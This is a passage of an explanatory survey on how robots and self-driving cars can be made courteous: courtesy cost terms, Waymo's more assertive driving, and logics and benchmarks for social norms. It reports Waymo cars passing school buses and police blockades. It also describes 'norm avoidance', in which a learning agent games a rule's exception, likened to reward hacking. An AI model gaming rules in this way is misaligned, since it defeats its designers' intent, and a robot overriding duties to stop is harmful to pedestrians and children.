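Cutting in carries a penalty of 1 + 5*λ*, and leaving a wide gap carries a penalty of 3 + *λ*. The two are equal when the weight *λ* is 0.5. The car cuts in when *λ* is below 0.5, leaves a wide gap when it is between 0.5 and 3, and merges behind when it is above 3.

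Sun and colleagues found both kinds of change in simulations on a one-tenth-scale road. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, equivalent to about 31 km/h at full size, a selfish car left a small gap when it merged, forcing the human driver to brake. As *λ* rose, the gap widened until she could keep her speed. At a starting speed of 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind.

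In a left-turn simulation, a selfish car turned across the path of an oncoming driver, who had to brake. A courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

In the third set of simulations, an obstruction blocked the robot car's lane on a two-way road, so the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past. A selfish car pulled out at once, whereas a courteous one let the oncoming human driver through first. Sun and colleagues then added another car, behind the robot car, that might also pull out in front of the human. With a high enough *λ*, the robot car backed up to block the car behind until the human was safely past.

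Nobody had programmed that manoeuvre. It resulted from a cost function that included one person's convenience but not that of anyone in the car behind. Sun and colleagues concede that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads, and that the problem of being courteous to many people at once remains unsolved.

### Three reference cases

The courtesy term depends on what the car compares its behaviour with. Sun and colleagues tried three reference cases:

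- **The robot car is absent.** The driver has the road to herself as far as this car is concerned.
- **The robot car is fully helpful.** It does whatever would make her journey easiest, such as braking to let her in.
- **The robot car carries on as before.** It keeps its present speed, and she does the best she can around it.

All three gave the same result in the lane changes and the left turn, because in each reference case the human would have driven on at her own speed. Their results differed when a human wanted to turn right into the path of a robot car approaching from her left.

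When a driver is waiting to turn, the robot car's choice depends on the reference case. If the reference case is the robot car being absent or fully helpful, she could turn at once, so making her wait adds to her cost, and a courteous car slows down to let her out. If the reference case is the robot car keeping its current speed, she would have had to wait anyway. Going first then adds nothing to her cost, and the courtesy term is zero. The car goes first because braking would only raise its own cost.

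The same thing happens in the earlier doorway example, where the person has to wait eight seconds if the robot goes first. Her delay is eight seconds when measured against a baseline with no robot, but if the baseline is a robot already on its way through, the delay is zero and no value of *λ* will make the robot yield.

Choosing a reference case therefore means deciding what each side is entitled to. Traffic law usually gives a car on a main road priority over a human joining from a side road, and using the third reference case gives the same result. At a doorway, where people usually let pushchairs through, a robot judged against that reference case would be excused for barging in as long as it had been barging all along. A designer could instead use what people in the building expect the robot to do as the reference case. The courtesy term would then measure departures from a local norm,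 but the designer would need to know that norm.

### Do human drivers show courtesy?

Sun and colleagues also used the courtesy term to explain how people drive. They took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle paths recorded by cameras on nearby buildings. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer two cost functions from 100 of these lane changes. The first covered speed, comfort, progress towards the new lane and distance from other cars, and the second added the courtesy term to these.

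They then used each cost function to plan the remaining 53 lane changes. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to those the human drivers had taken, and they left more room for the driver behind. This is better evidence than a closer fit to the first 100 would have been, because adding a term nearly always improves a model's fit to the data used to train it.

The result doesn't prove that the drivers were being considerate, because leaving a wide gap also lowers a driver's own risk of being hit from behind. The selfish cost function included distance from other cars only in a simple form, so the courtesy term may partly reflect self-protection. Sun and colleagues doubt that designers should copy the weight people give to courtesy, because people may not drive the way we want machines to drive. They suggest that a car without passengers could give courtesy more weight than human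 drivers do.

A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018), used courtesy to predict who would yield when a car joined the same motorway from a slip road. The model first estimates whether a driver will yield or pass, then predicts the driver's path. The researchers included courtesy only in the cost function of a driver merging in front of another, because they thought drivers without right of way have more reason to care about it.

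They trained the model on 80 merges and tested it on 54 others. Its combined score for three types of error was 0.205, compared with 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method. It was worse than both at giving a high probability to what actually happened, with an error of 0.112 against 0.056 and 0.070. Its overall advantage came from raising fewer false alarms about aggressive driving and missing fewer dangerous manoeuvres. The test compared whole methods, so it doesn't isolate how much the courtesy term contributed.

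### Harm done and social value orientation

Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT (2019) took a different measure of consideration from social psychology. A person's social value orientation describes how she weighs her own rewards against other people's. They expressed it as an angle, *φ* (phi), in the utility function

cos *φ* × own payoff + sin *φ* × other's payoff

At 0° a driver is purely egoistic, at 45° she values her own payoff and the other driver's equally, and at 90° she is purely altruistic. A driver with a negative angle is willing to accept a lower payoff to make others worse off. Schwarting and colleagues estimated each human driver's angle from the way she drove, so that a self-driving car could predict who was likely to let it in. Estimating the angle reduced the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25% on recorded motorway merges.

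This utility function includes the other person's whole payoff, whereas the courtesy term counts only harm relative to the reference case. Suppose heavy traffic is keeping a driver stuck in a side road. If the robot car stops to let her out, it loses 2 points and saves her 5. If the reference case is the robot car's absence, the other traffic would have kept her waiting just as long. Driving past her therefore does no harm and letting her out earns no credit, so a car with the courtesy term drives on. A car with a social value orientation lets her out if 5 sin *φ* is greater than 2 cos *φ*, which is true for angles from about 22° to 90°.

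Sun and colleagues rejected weighing the other driver's whole cost because it would penalise the car for costs it hadn't caused and might make it too cautious. That argument doesn't hold when the reference case is a fully helpful robot car. The driver's reference cost is then the lowest she could have, so no plan can beat it and the limit at zero never applies. Subtracting the same fixed number from every plan's cost doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so the car behaves exactly as if it weighed her whole cost, with *λ* equal to the tangent of *φ*. The weight of 0.5 at which the car in the table stops cutting in corresponds to an angle of about 27°.

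The two approaches differ in practice only when the robot car can leave someone better off than in the reference case. A designer who wants the car to avoid causing trouble can use the courtesy term with a modest reference case, but a car meant to do favours needs social value orientation or the fully helpful reference case.

### Exploiting a machine that always yields

People may take advantage of a machine that reliably gives way. Game theorists describe this as a game of chicken, in which two players head for the same spot and each wants the other to stop. In this version, which uses invented values, a pedestrian and a car meet where neither clearly has priority.

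| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Both lose 100 | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian loses 1, car loses 0 | Both lose 1 |

In each of the two stable outcomes, one side goes and the other waits. Stepping out is worthwhile for the pedestrian only if she is more than 99% certain that the car will yield. Human drivers may be distracted or drunk, so she usually waits.

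If pedestrians know that a car will always yield, they will step out every time and the car will have to wait. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, argued in 2018 that pedestrians could then cross with impunity and that self-driving cars would make slow progress in busy city centres. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* makes a similar prediction and reports that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that a robotaxi won't insist on its right of way.

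One response is to make the car less predictable. Charles Fox and colleagues (2018) analysed a version of the game in which a car and a pedestrian approach a crossing step by step and can slow down at any point. They found that the best strategy for each side leaves a small chance that neither yields and they collide. No manufacturer could defend a car that occasionally hits a pedestrian so that others will give way. Fox's group later studied milder penalties, such as the car coming close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable.

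A car can also signal early that it won't give way, by keeping a steady speed while there is still time for both sides to stop. This encourages people to wait if they are unsure what the car will do, but anyone who knows that it will brake in an emergency can step out anyway. Cities could deter this by putting up barriers or enforcing jaywalking laws, but these measures would place some burden on everyone who walks.

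The game as drawn also leaves out social norms. Changing Lanes describes the custom among pedestrians of crossing against traffic only if it won't slow anyone down. If breaking that custom brings disapproval worth 2 points, a pedestrian loses 2 points by stepping out in front of a car that is certain to stop and only 1 by waiting, so she waits. Bicchieri's norm of cleaning works the same way for the roommates. The crossing norm may be weaker with robotaxis, because an empty one has nobody in it to disapprove, though passengers and drivers stuck behind still could.

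The prediction also assumes that robotaxis always yield, but they haven't always done so. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco.

### How robotaxis became more assertive

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has deliberately made its cars less deferential. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the journalist Katherine Bindley said that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always used to let the human go first.

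By mid-2025, Waymos had begun to drive more assertively. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes them starting to roll at a crossing when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, as many human drivers do. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that assertive driving is safer because other people can predict it.

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, who said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Waymos will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery lorry, because the rule against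 crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic.

Ludwick's point about disruption shows a gap in the courtesy term, which covers only one other person. Suppose a car stops to save a pedestrian five seconds, and four cars behind it each lose three seconds. Stopping is courteous to the pedestrian but can be inconsiderate to the drivers behind, who lose twelve seconds between them.

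Some people disliked the new behaviour. One pedestrian told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, and Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents.

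Either a smaller weight on courtesy or a less generous reference case would produce the change that people noticed, but Waymo hasn't publicly explained the change in that much detail. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. But crash figures don't show whether the cars yield when they should, since they leave out incidents such as a pedestrian stepping back onto the kerb because a car didn't stop.

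Some situations require a car to stop, however long the wait. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* summarises reports of at least 24 violations involving school buses in Austin since the start of the 2025 school year. At least four came after a December software recall meant to fix the problem. In one of these, on 19 January 2026, a Waymo drove past a bus with its stop arm out while children waited to cross. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* links these failures to Waymo's attempt to make its cars drive more assertively, though a car that failed to recognise the bus or its stop arm would behave the same way.

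The problem extends beyond buses. Woodard (2026) reports in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* that in November 2026 a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. A planner that weighs its own delay against other people's inconvenience might choose such a manoeuvre if the road ahead looked clear. That is a reason to write some duties to yield as rules the planner can't trade away, and to reserve the courtesy weight for cases like the four-way stop, where drivers do negotiate.

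## How can a norm be written as a rule that a robot plans around?

Designers can write a duty, such as stopping for a school bus, as a rule if they don't want the planner to trade it away. The rule makes an action or a situation obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given context. For example, "Stay out of the doorway while a person is in it" is a prohibition that applies when the doorway is occupied. A program can check a plan against this rule before the robot moves, and can cite the rule if someone asks why the robot stopped.

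### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, provides a notation for such rules. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) writes O*p* when *p* is obligatory, F*p* when it is forbidden and P*p* when it is permitted. Each can be defined using the others, since forbidding *p* is the same as requiring not-*p*, and *p* is permitted if not-*p* isn't obligatory. A vertical bar introduces the context, so F(stop | on road) means that a vehicle must not stop when it is on a road.

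In this logic, a program given two duties that can't both be met could derive a duty to do anything at all. Suppose a robot must wait for a pushchair and must also deliver blood at once. The usual principles allow the program to merge these into one duty to do both, which is impossible, and in classical logic anything follows from an impossibility. Logicians call this "normative explosion", and Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give it as a reason not to rely on logic alone. They add that the known ways of blocking it weaken principles that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

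Exceptions can prevent some conflicts between norms. In a defeasible logic, an exception cancels the general rule instead of contradicting it, so a robot following "wait for pushchairs, unless carrying blood" has only one duty when it meets a pushchair. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) developed such a logic for norms that gain exceptions as people change their minds, and proved that it resolves the resulting conflicts.

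A robot needs a program that can act on a logic of duties. Many designers use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. The agent's beliefs describe the world, its desires are the situations it is meant to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has started to carry out. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, chooses goals and plans, and acts. A norm can add a goal, such as greeting a visitor, or rule out a plan. The post-office robot that Ribino and Lodato describe works this way.

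### The doorway rule in temporal logic

Manners depend heavily on timing and order, which linear temporal logic (LTL) can express. It describes a sequence of time steps with four main operators:

- G *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step ("always").
- F *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step ("eventually"). F no longer means "forbidden" here.
- X *p*: *p* is true at the next step.
- *p* U *q*: *q* becomes true eventually, and *p* stays true until then.

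With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the doorway rule is

G (person in doorway → ¬ robot in doorway)

In words, it is always the case that if a person is in the doorway, the robot isn't. To apply this rule at a given step, a program needs to know only where everyone is at that moment. Other courtesies depend on the past. If a person says "wait", the robot should stay out of the doorway until she says "go ahead":

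G ("wait" → (¬ robot in doorway U "go ahead"))

The "until" operator requires the second event to happen at some point. If she says "wait" and then walks off without another word, the robot can't satisfy this rule no matter how long it waits. The designer would have to write the rule so that her leaving also releases the robot.

The state of an MDP may record where the robot and the person are, but not what she said a minute ago. A standard algorithm solves this by turning the formula into an automaton, which is a diagram of a few states with arrows showing which events lead from one to another. The automaton for the second rule has three states:

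- **Free.** Nobody has told the robot to wait, or someone has since released it.
- **Told to wait.** The person has said "wait" and hasn't yet said "go ahead".
- **Broken.** The robot entered the doorway when it should have been waiting. No arrow leads out of this state.

The rule covers a sequence with no end, so the test depends on which states the automaton keeps returning to. The robot satisfies the rule if the automaton returns to "free" again and again and never reaches "broken". Computer scientists call an automaton with this kind of test a deterministic Rabin automaton.

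The planner then pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. If the MDP has 100 states, the combined model, or product MDP, has 300. "Robot at the threshold, doorway empty" is now paired separately with "free", where the robot may go, and "told to wait", where it may not. Each paired state includes all the history needed to apply the rule, so an ordinary MDP planner can use the combined model. The planner finds groups of paired states where the robot can remain forever while satisfying the rule, then chooses the actions most likely to bring the robot into one of those groups.

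This calculation lists the actions that comply with the norm in each situation. A second program can then pick the fastest or most efficient action from that list.

### Measuring how badly a robot breaks a rule

A method that only maximizes the probability of perfect compliance can't rank plans when perfect compliance is impossible. Every plan then has a probability of zero, so a plan that briefly blocks a doorway scores the same as one that parks the robot there. The planner needs some measure of how bad each violation is.

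Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, measure a norm violation by the time steps that would have to be deleted from the record for the rule to hold in what remains. Each deleted step *t* has weight γ*ᵗ*, where γ is the discount factor from the MDP and steps are numbered from zero. The violation cost is the smallest total weight of deleted steps that makes the rule hold.

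Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is in the occupied doorway at steps 3 and 4. Both steps have to be removed, so the violation cost is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 0.729 + 0.656 = 1.385. If the robot is there only at step 4, the cost is 0.656. So when a violation is unavoidable, the planner will keep it short.

Discounting also gives a late violation a lower cost than an early one. Spending steps 13 and 14 in the occupied doorway has a cost of 0.483, about a third of the cost of spending steps 3 and 4 there, although the person in the doorway is just as inconvenienced. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting debatable, but they use it because a violation that never ends would otherwise have an infinite cost. One alternative is to average the cost over all time, but then a temporary violation wouldn't count at all.

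Striking out steps also produces an odd result for rules that begin with a request. Suppose the person says "wait" at step 2, the robot enters the doorway anyway for steps 5, 6 and 7, and she says "go ahead" at step 9. Deleting the three steps in the doorway has a cost of 1.60. Deleting step 2, when she spoke, has a cost of 0.81, and the rule then holds because the record no longer contains a request. The violation cost is the lower figure, and it stays at 0.81 however long the robot ignores her. To make the cost rise with each step of disobedience, the designer could include "she wants the robot to wait" in the description of every step, but the robot would then need another way to track her wishes.

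### Settling conflicts between norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz use penalties to decide which norm to suspend when norms conflict. Each norm has its own automaton and a weight. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step, and the planner adds the norm's weight, discounted as before, to the total penalty. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. After each move, the program also reconsiders which past steps to count as suspended, so the robot doesn't keep following a plan that no longer makes sense after an unlucky outcome.

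Suppose a robot carrying urgent medicine meets someone at a doorway. The norm of giving way has a weight of 4, and the norm against delivering the medicine late has a weight of 10. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking a norm is its weight times the number of steps for which it is broken. Going first would break the first norm for two steps, a penalty of 8. Waiting would make the medicine five steps late, a penalty of 50, so the robot goes first. If it were carrying ordinary post, with a weight of 1 for lateness, the penalty for waiting would be only 5 and the robot would give way.

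Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shared two rooms with a person. It had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to someone who is speaking (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99. When cleaning was its only duty, the robot suspended it now and then to recharge, since a flat battery would have ended its cleaning for good. The other three scenarios involved conflicts:

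| Situation | What the robot did | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot | Waited three steps for it to dry: 2.97 | Vacuum it up: at least 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Vacuumed it up: 200 | Leave it for one step: 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone | Interrupted the call to warn them, then left the glass: 103.96 | Vacuum it up: 200 |

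In the third conflict, as in many everyday ones, a small rudeness avoids a greater harm. But the result depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. Of the 103.96 points, 100 are the discounted cost of leaving the room dirty for ever. With a discount factor of 0.996, that cost would rise to 250 and the robot would vacuum up the glass, damaging itself. A designer who sets the weights carefully but takes the discount factor from a textbook may therefore get behaviour nobody intended.

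Weights also bring back part of the trade-off that the rules were meant to prevent. Enough small violations can outweigh a large one, so a car with a weighted duty to stop for school buses might still drive past one if waiting broke enough other norms. Under a strict priority ordering, no number of violations of a lower norm can justify breaking a higher one. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe combining the two, with weights deciding only between norms of equal priority, but their vacuum cleaner used weights alone.

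The method also becomes impractical as the number of norms grows. Ten norms with three-state automata would multiply the number of states by 59,049, and at each step the robot would have to choose among 1,024 combinations of norms to keep or suspend. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest having the planner consider only the norms likely to matter in a given situation. They assume that the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action, which is seldom true outside a simulation.

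*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues, however, that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when the norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which actions to prefer can't represent the conflict, so it can't give a genuine explanation. The medicine robot could tell the person at the door which norm it had suspended and which other norm had taken priority. It couldn't explain why medicine has a weight of 10, because the designer chose that number.

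### SONAR, a robot with vague rules

People rarely state norms as precisely as LTL requires. They say "don't stand too close" without giving a distance. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) handles such vagueness by combining a BDI agent with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Two metres might count as "low" distance to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2.

SONAR first uses fuzzy rules to interpret the situation, so that a medium distance suggests a social encounter and a short one suggests a personal conversation. It then applies obligations and prohibitions, each with a condition and a target. For example, the robot must greet anyone at a social distance whom it hasn't yet greeted, and it must not raise any other topic first. More fuzzy rules set how the robot acts, such as using a quiet voice for a personal conversation. When several plans compete,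 the robot follows a fixed order, with greetings first and ordinary replies last. The designers wrote the rules so that they wouldn't conflict, so SONAR didn't have to solve the kind of problem that the vacuum cleaner did.

In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to two versions of a small humanoid robot called Nao, in random order. One ran SONAR with its social rules. The other had the rules switched off and simply spoke the replies of a language model, the same early Microsoft model that both versions used. Participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat and played the part, told it a secret, showed interest in an object, and said goodbye. The table shows how SONAR did:

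| Task | Success rate | Times the robot reacted at the wrong moment |
|---|---|---|
| Greet the participant | 96% | 0 |
| Defer to a "captain" | 100% | 11 |
| Reassure someone telling a secret | 72% | 9 |
| Notice interest in an object | 52% | 26 |
| Say goodbye | 64% | 3 |

Many of these errors came from perception and from crude conditions in the rules. The deference rule applied whenever the robot saw the hat, so the robot sometimes began saluting while the hat was still on the table. The figure for secrets understates the robot's performance, because five participants never told one and the robot responded correctly to 18 of the other 20. The rules added little delay, raising the mean response time from 1.53 to 1.87 seconds.

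Participants found the SONAR version more considerate, sociable and enjoyable, and the largest difference was in how appropriate they thought its behaviour was. The paper's abstract also reports greater trust, but its results section shows no significant difference in trust. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad compared answers to about 65 questions, and 21 significantly favoured SONAR, where one would expect about three by chance. But the SONAR version also asked questions, gestured more and started conversations, and participants often described the other version as passive. The study therefore can't separate the effect of following norms from that of being livelier.

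The robot can also adapt the meanings of its words to local habits, which Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested separately in simulation. They gave a robot rules such as "keep a medium distance in social situations" and let it learn what "medium" meant in two invented societies. A medium distance was about 0.92 metres in one society and about 1 metre in the other. After observing enough interactions of a given kind, the robot moved the centre of its category towards the average it had seen.

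Each run had 1,000 observations. When the robot needed ten examples of a situation before adjusting, it first adjusted after 73 observations. On the paper's own scale, the error in the centres of its categories averaged 7.2 over a whole run but about 0.3 over the last 200 observations. That later error was nearly as low when the robot misread a fifth of the situations. The robot was less successful at learning how much people's behaviour varied, and its error in estimating this variation often barely fell with correct information.

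These simulations show that a robot can learn what a word in a rule means locally, but the simulated people always followed the same rules the robot started with. A robot in a real town might have the wrong rule altogether. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad accept that nobody can write rules by hand for every situation, and they plan to have later versions learn the norms.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's design, π-NoCCHIO, is for agents that learn by trial and error. It is named after Pinocchio, the puppet who does whatever brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to advise him. The learning agent corresponds to Pinocchio, and the cricket to a "judge", a program that examines the result of each action and reports whether the action broke a norm.

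Norms often have exceptions, and the people affected may disagree about them. A judge can't consult them all in the fraction of a second before a car has to act, so each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules for producing arguments from the facts. Alcaraz's example is the norm against stopping on the road. A taxi company's avatar argues for an exception so that taxis can let passengers in and out, but withdraws it if the taxi is off duty. The police avatar opposes the exception if there is a parking space nearby or the road is fast.

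The judge combines the arguments and works out which ones stand. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other standing arguments defeat everything that does. When a working taxi stops on a quiet street with no parking space, the exception stands and the taxi has not broken the norm. If there is a space, the police argument defeats the exception, the prohibition applies again, and the judge reports a violation. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the status of the norm is still unclear, the judge doesn't enforce it. That default may suit parking, but for a school bus the safer default would be to stop.

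The agent keeps two running estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. π-NoCCHIO builds on an earlier design by Emery Neufeld, in which the agent first discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and then takes the most rewarding of the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping illegally earns a taxi 10 points and driving on to a parking space earns 7. If the designer subtracted 2 points for a violation, the taxi would still stop illegally, because 8 points is more than 7. With separate estimates and a limit of zero violations, it drives on no matter how many points stopping would earn. Alcaraz's reason for keeping the two estimates separate is that a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty.

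An agent that can't make up for breaking a norm by earning more reward may still find a way around the norm. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a delivery robot that may go first when it carries medicine could learn to keep a packet of aspirin on board so that the exception applies. Alcaraz argues that writing the norms more carefully isn't enough, because conceptual flaws have escaped notice many times in the history of computing. The thesis therefore also proposes changes to the learning method.

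Agents that learn norms also struggle to decide what to do after breaking one. For example, a robot that wrongly enters a doorway should back out, a duty it has only because of its mistake. Schmitt (2025) combined a learning agent with a logic-based planner and found that the agent learned fixed norms but still had difficulty with changing norms and with duties that arise from a violation.

### The spirit of a norm

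A robot can follow the doorway rule exactly and still be a nuisance. It might stop just outside the doorway, blocking the woman with the pushchair. Or she might stand in the doorway to hold the door open for the robot. The robot can't enter under the rule while she is there, so the two wait for each other.

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches to machine ethics had dealt with this problem. A rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit, and they use scenarios from several contexts to show why a machine may need to make that spirit explicit. Their criticism is more credible because Scheutz helped develop the LTL approach.

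A designer could add more exceptions. "Unless she is holding the door for the robot" would deal with the second case, and the Pinocchio pipeline allows it as one of an avatar's arguments. But someone has to think of each exception beforehand, and the robot has to recognise when it applies. Telling whether a person is holding a door or just standing there requires some understanding of what she is trying to do.

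Another option is to write the purpose into the rule, for instance "don't delay people at doors". That covers both cases, but the robot must then predict how its position will affect her journey, much as the car does when it calculates the courtesy term. For the specific problem of blocking the doorway, a cost function that counts her delay would work better than the original rule, because it would penalise the robot for stopping in her way.

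Arnold and Scheutz nevertheless argue that purely data-driven value alignment, such as reinforcement learning, is inadequate for robots that deal with people in real time. They propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference. At the doorway, the robot could learn from data that people usually wait for pushchairs, and infer that they wait so that the pushchair can get through. When the woman holds the door and nods, it could then work out that the polite thing is to go.

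## Can machines learn which norms apply?

SONAR learned how far apart people stood in two simulated societies, but its designers had already given it the rule about keeping a distance. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to find out for itself which rules people there enforce, and then act on them. Researchers call this ability normative competence.

Following a norm involves knowledge, attention and action, and a machine can fail at any of them. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a doorway just as a woman with a pushchair comes the other way. If someone asked the robot who should go first, it might give the right answer. It might still not notice that the rule applies here, because it was told only which parcel to take to which room. Even if it notices, it might go first because waiting would make it late. Asking a machine questions tests only its knowledge. To test attention and action,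 researchers have to give it an ordinary task and see how it behaves.

### Asking people for their norms

One way to find a building's norms is to ask the people who use it. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) define a norm much as Bicchieri does, but add a measure of how strongly people demand that others comply, from −1 (the strictest prohibition) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (the strictest requirement).

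The paper reports two experiments, both with people. In one, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a restaurant and a boardroom. One group had a minute per picture to type what people are supposed to do there, and another had a minute to type what people aren't allowed to do. The researchers then listed the ten most common requirements and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight places. Of the 80 requirements, 70 were listed for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

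In the other experiment, 100 people saw a picture of a place and a series of actions, and pressed a key to say whether each action was required (or prohibited) there. Half the actions came from the list for that place and half from lists for other places. People recognised over 90% of the place's requirements, although far fewer had thought of any given one unprompted. They were slower and less consistent with prohibitions. Designers who only ask open questions will therefore miss norms that almost everyone would recognise, and a robot given a single list of manners for every room will often have the wrong ones.

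Malle and colleagues propose loading the answers into the robot as a starting set and improving them through a game. The program suggests a plan for a task, such as taking medicine to a patient's room, and people from the hospital correct it. They might say that it has mistaken the context, missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong strength. For example, a robot that has learned to be quiet in patients' rooms also has to learn to answer when a patient asks it a question.

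The game takes place in text or virtual reality, where mistakes do no harm. This helps in teaching prohibitions, which are hard for a robot to learn by watching people because those who respect a prohibition rarely demonstrate breaking it. But the paper only proposes the game. The experiments show that people have norms to teach, but not how well a robot would learn them.

### How much models know when asked

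Collecting norms building by building is slow, so other researchers have compiled large general collections of them. One of these, NormBank, was published by Caleb Ziems and colleagues in 2023 and has more than 150,000 entries. Each entry gives a setting, a behaviour, a label ("taboo", "expected" or "normal") and sometimes the conditions under which the label holds (Zhao, Song and colleagues, *NormAct*, 2026).

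Whether a norm applies can depend as much on the circumstances as on the country. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) give the example of small talk on public transport, which is normal in the United States but generally avoided by Danes unless the train is late. They took 3,023 dilemmas from listeners of a long-running Danish radio programme and compared the advice of six language models with the advice of the programme's panel. A small model from the French company Mistral agreed with the panel more than GPT-5 did, so a larger model doesn't necessarily match local norms better.

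Models do well when the norms are familiar and the questions are direct. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models that accept both text and images. They used 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about five norms, including keeping one's place in a queue and offering a seat to an elderly person. The models had to identify the norm and whether anyone broke it, praised someone for following it, or scolded someone for breaking it. On average, they answered 95% of the questions correctly from text and 84% from pictures. The models did worst on stories in which someone scolded bystanders for not objecting to a violation.

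That is good evidence that models can recognise textbook etiquette, but the test was easy in several ways. The stories were about 100 words long, and GPT-4o, which scored highest, had written them and drawn the comics. Two of the paper's authors set the correct answers, though outside readers who checked the answers for two of the five norms almost always agreed.

Real scenes are harder, partly because norms conflict in them. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about video clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The wearer ought to help but also keep a safe distance, and the best answer is to get to dry ground first. People chose both the right action and the right justification 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rezaei and colleagues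 attributed more than 70% of the models' errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misreading the picture.

Some errors on these multiple-choice questions may come from a tendency to pick whatever is visible in the scene, whether or not the wearer ought to do it. In a pilot using 543 of the questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an option describing something that happens in the video. Models often chose it and their accuracy fell, whereas adding an unrelated action had no such effect.

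Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's official answers. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, although the mowing wasn't finished. In their own test, a model has to propose actions itself instead of choosing from options, and support each one with reasons and visible facts. A program then measures how closely the result matches human annotators' notes. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385 out of 1. Models were usually better at describing the relevant facts than at proposing the full range of reasonable actions.

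A low score can simply mean that a person or model chose a different acceptable response from the annotators, so GPT-5.2's 0.385 doesn't mean that it behaves badly 60% of the time. When three people each said what they would do in 30 of the clips, their choices matched the annotators' at only 0.257, which shows that many situations have several acceptable responses. The models averaged between 0.28 and 0.39 across all 190 clips, but Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair contest between people and models.

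### What robots do without a reminder

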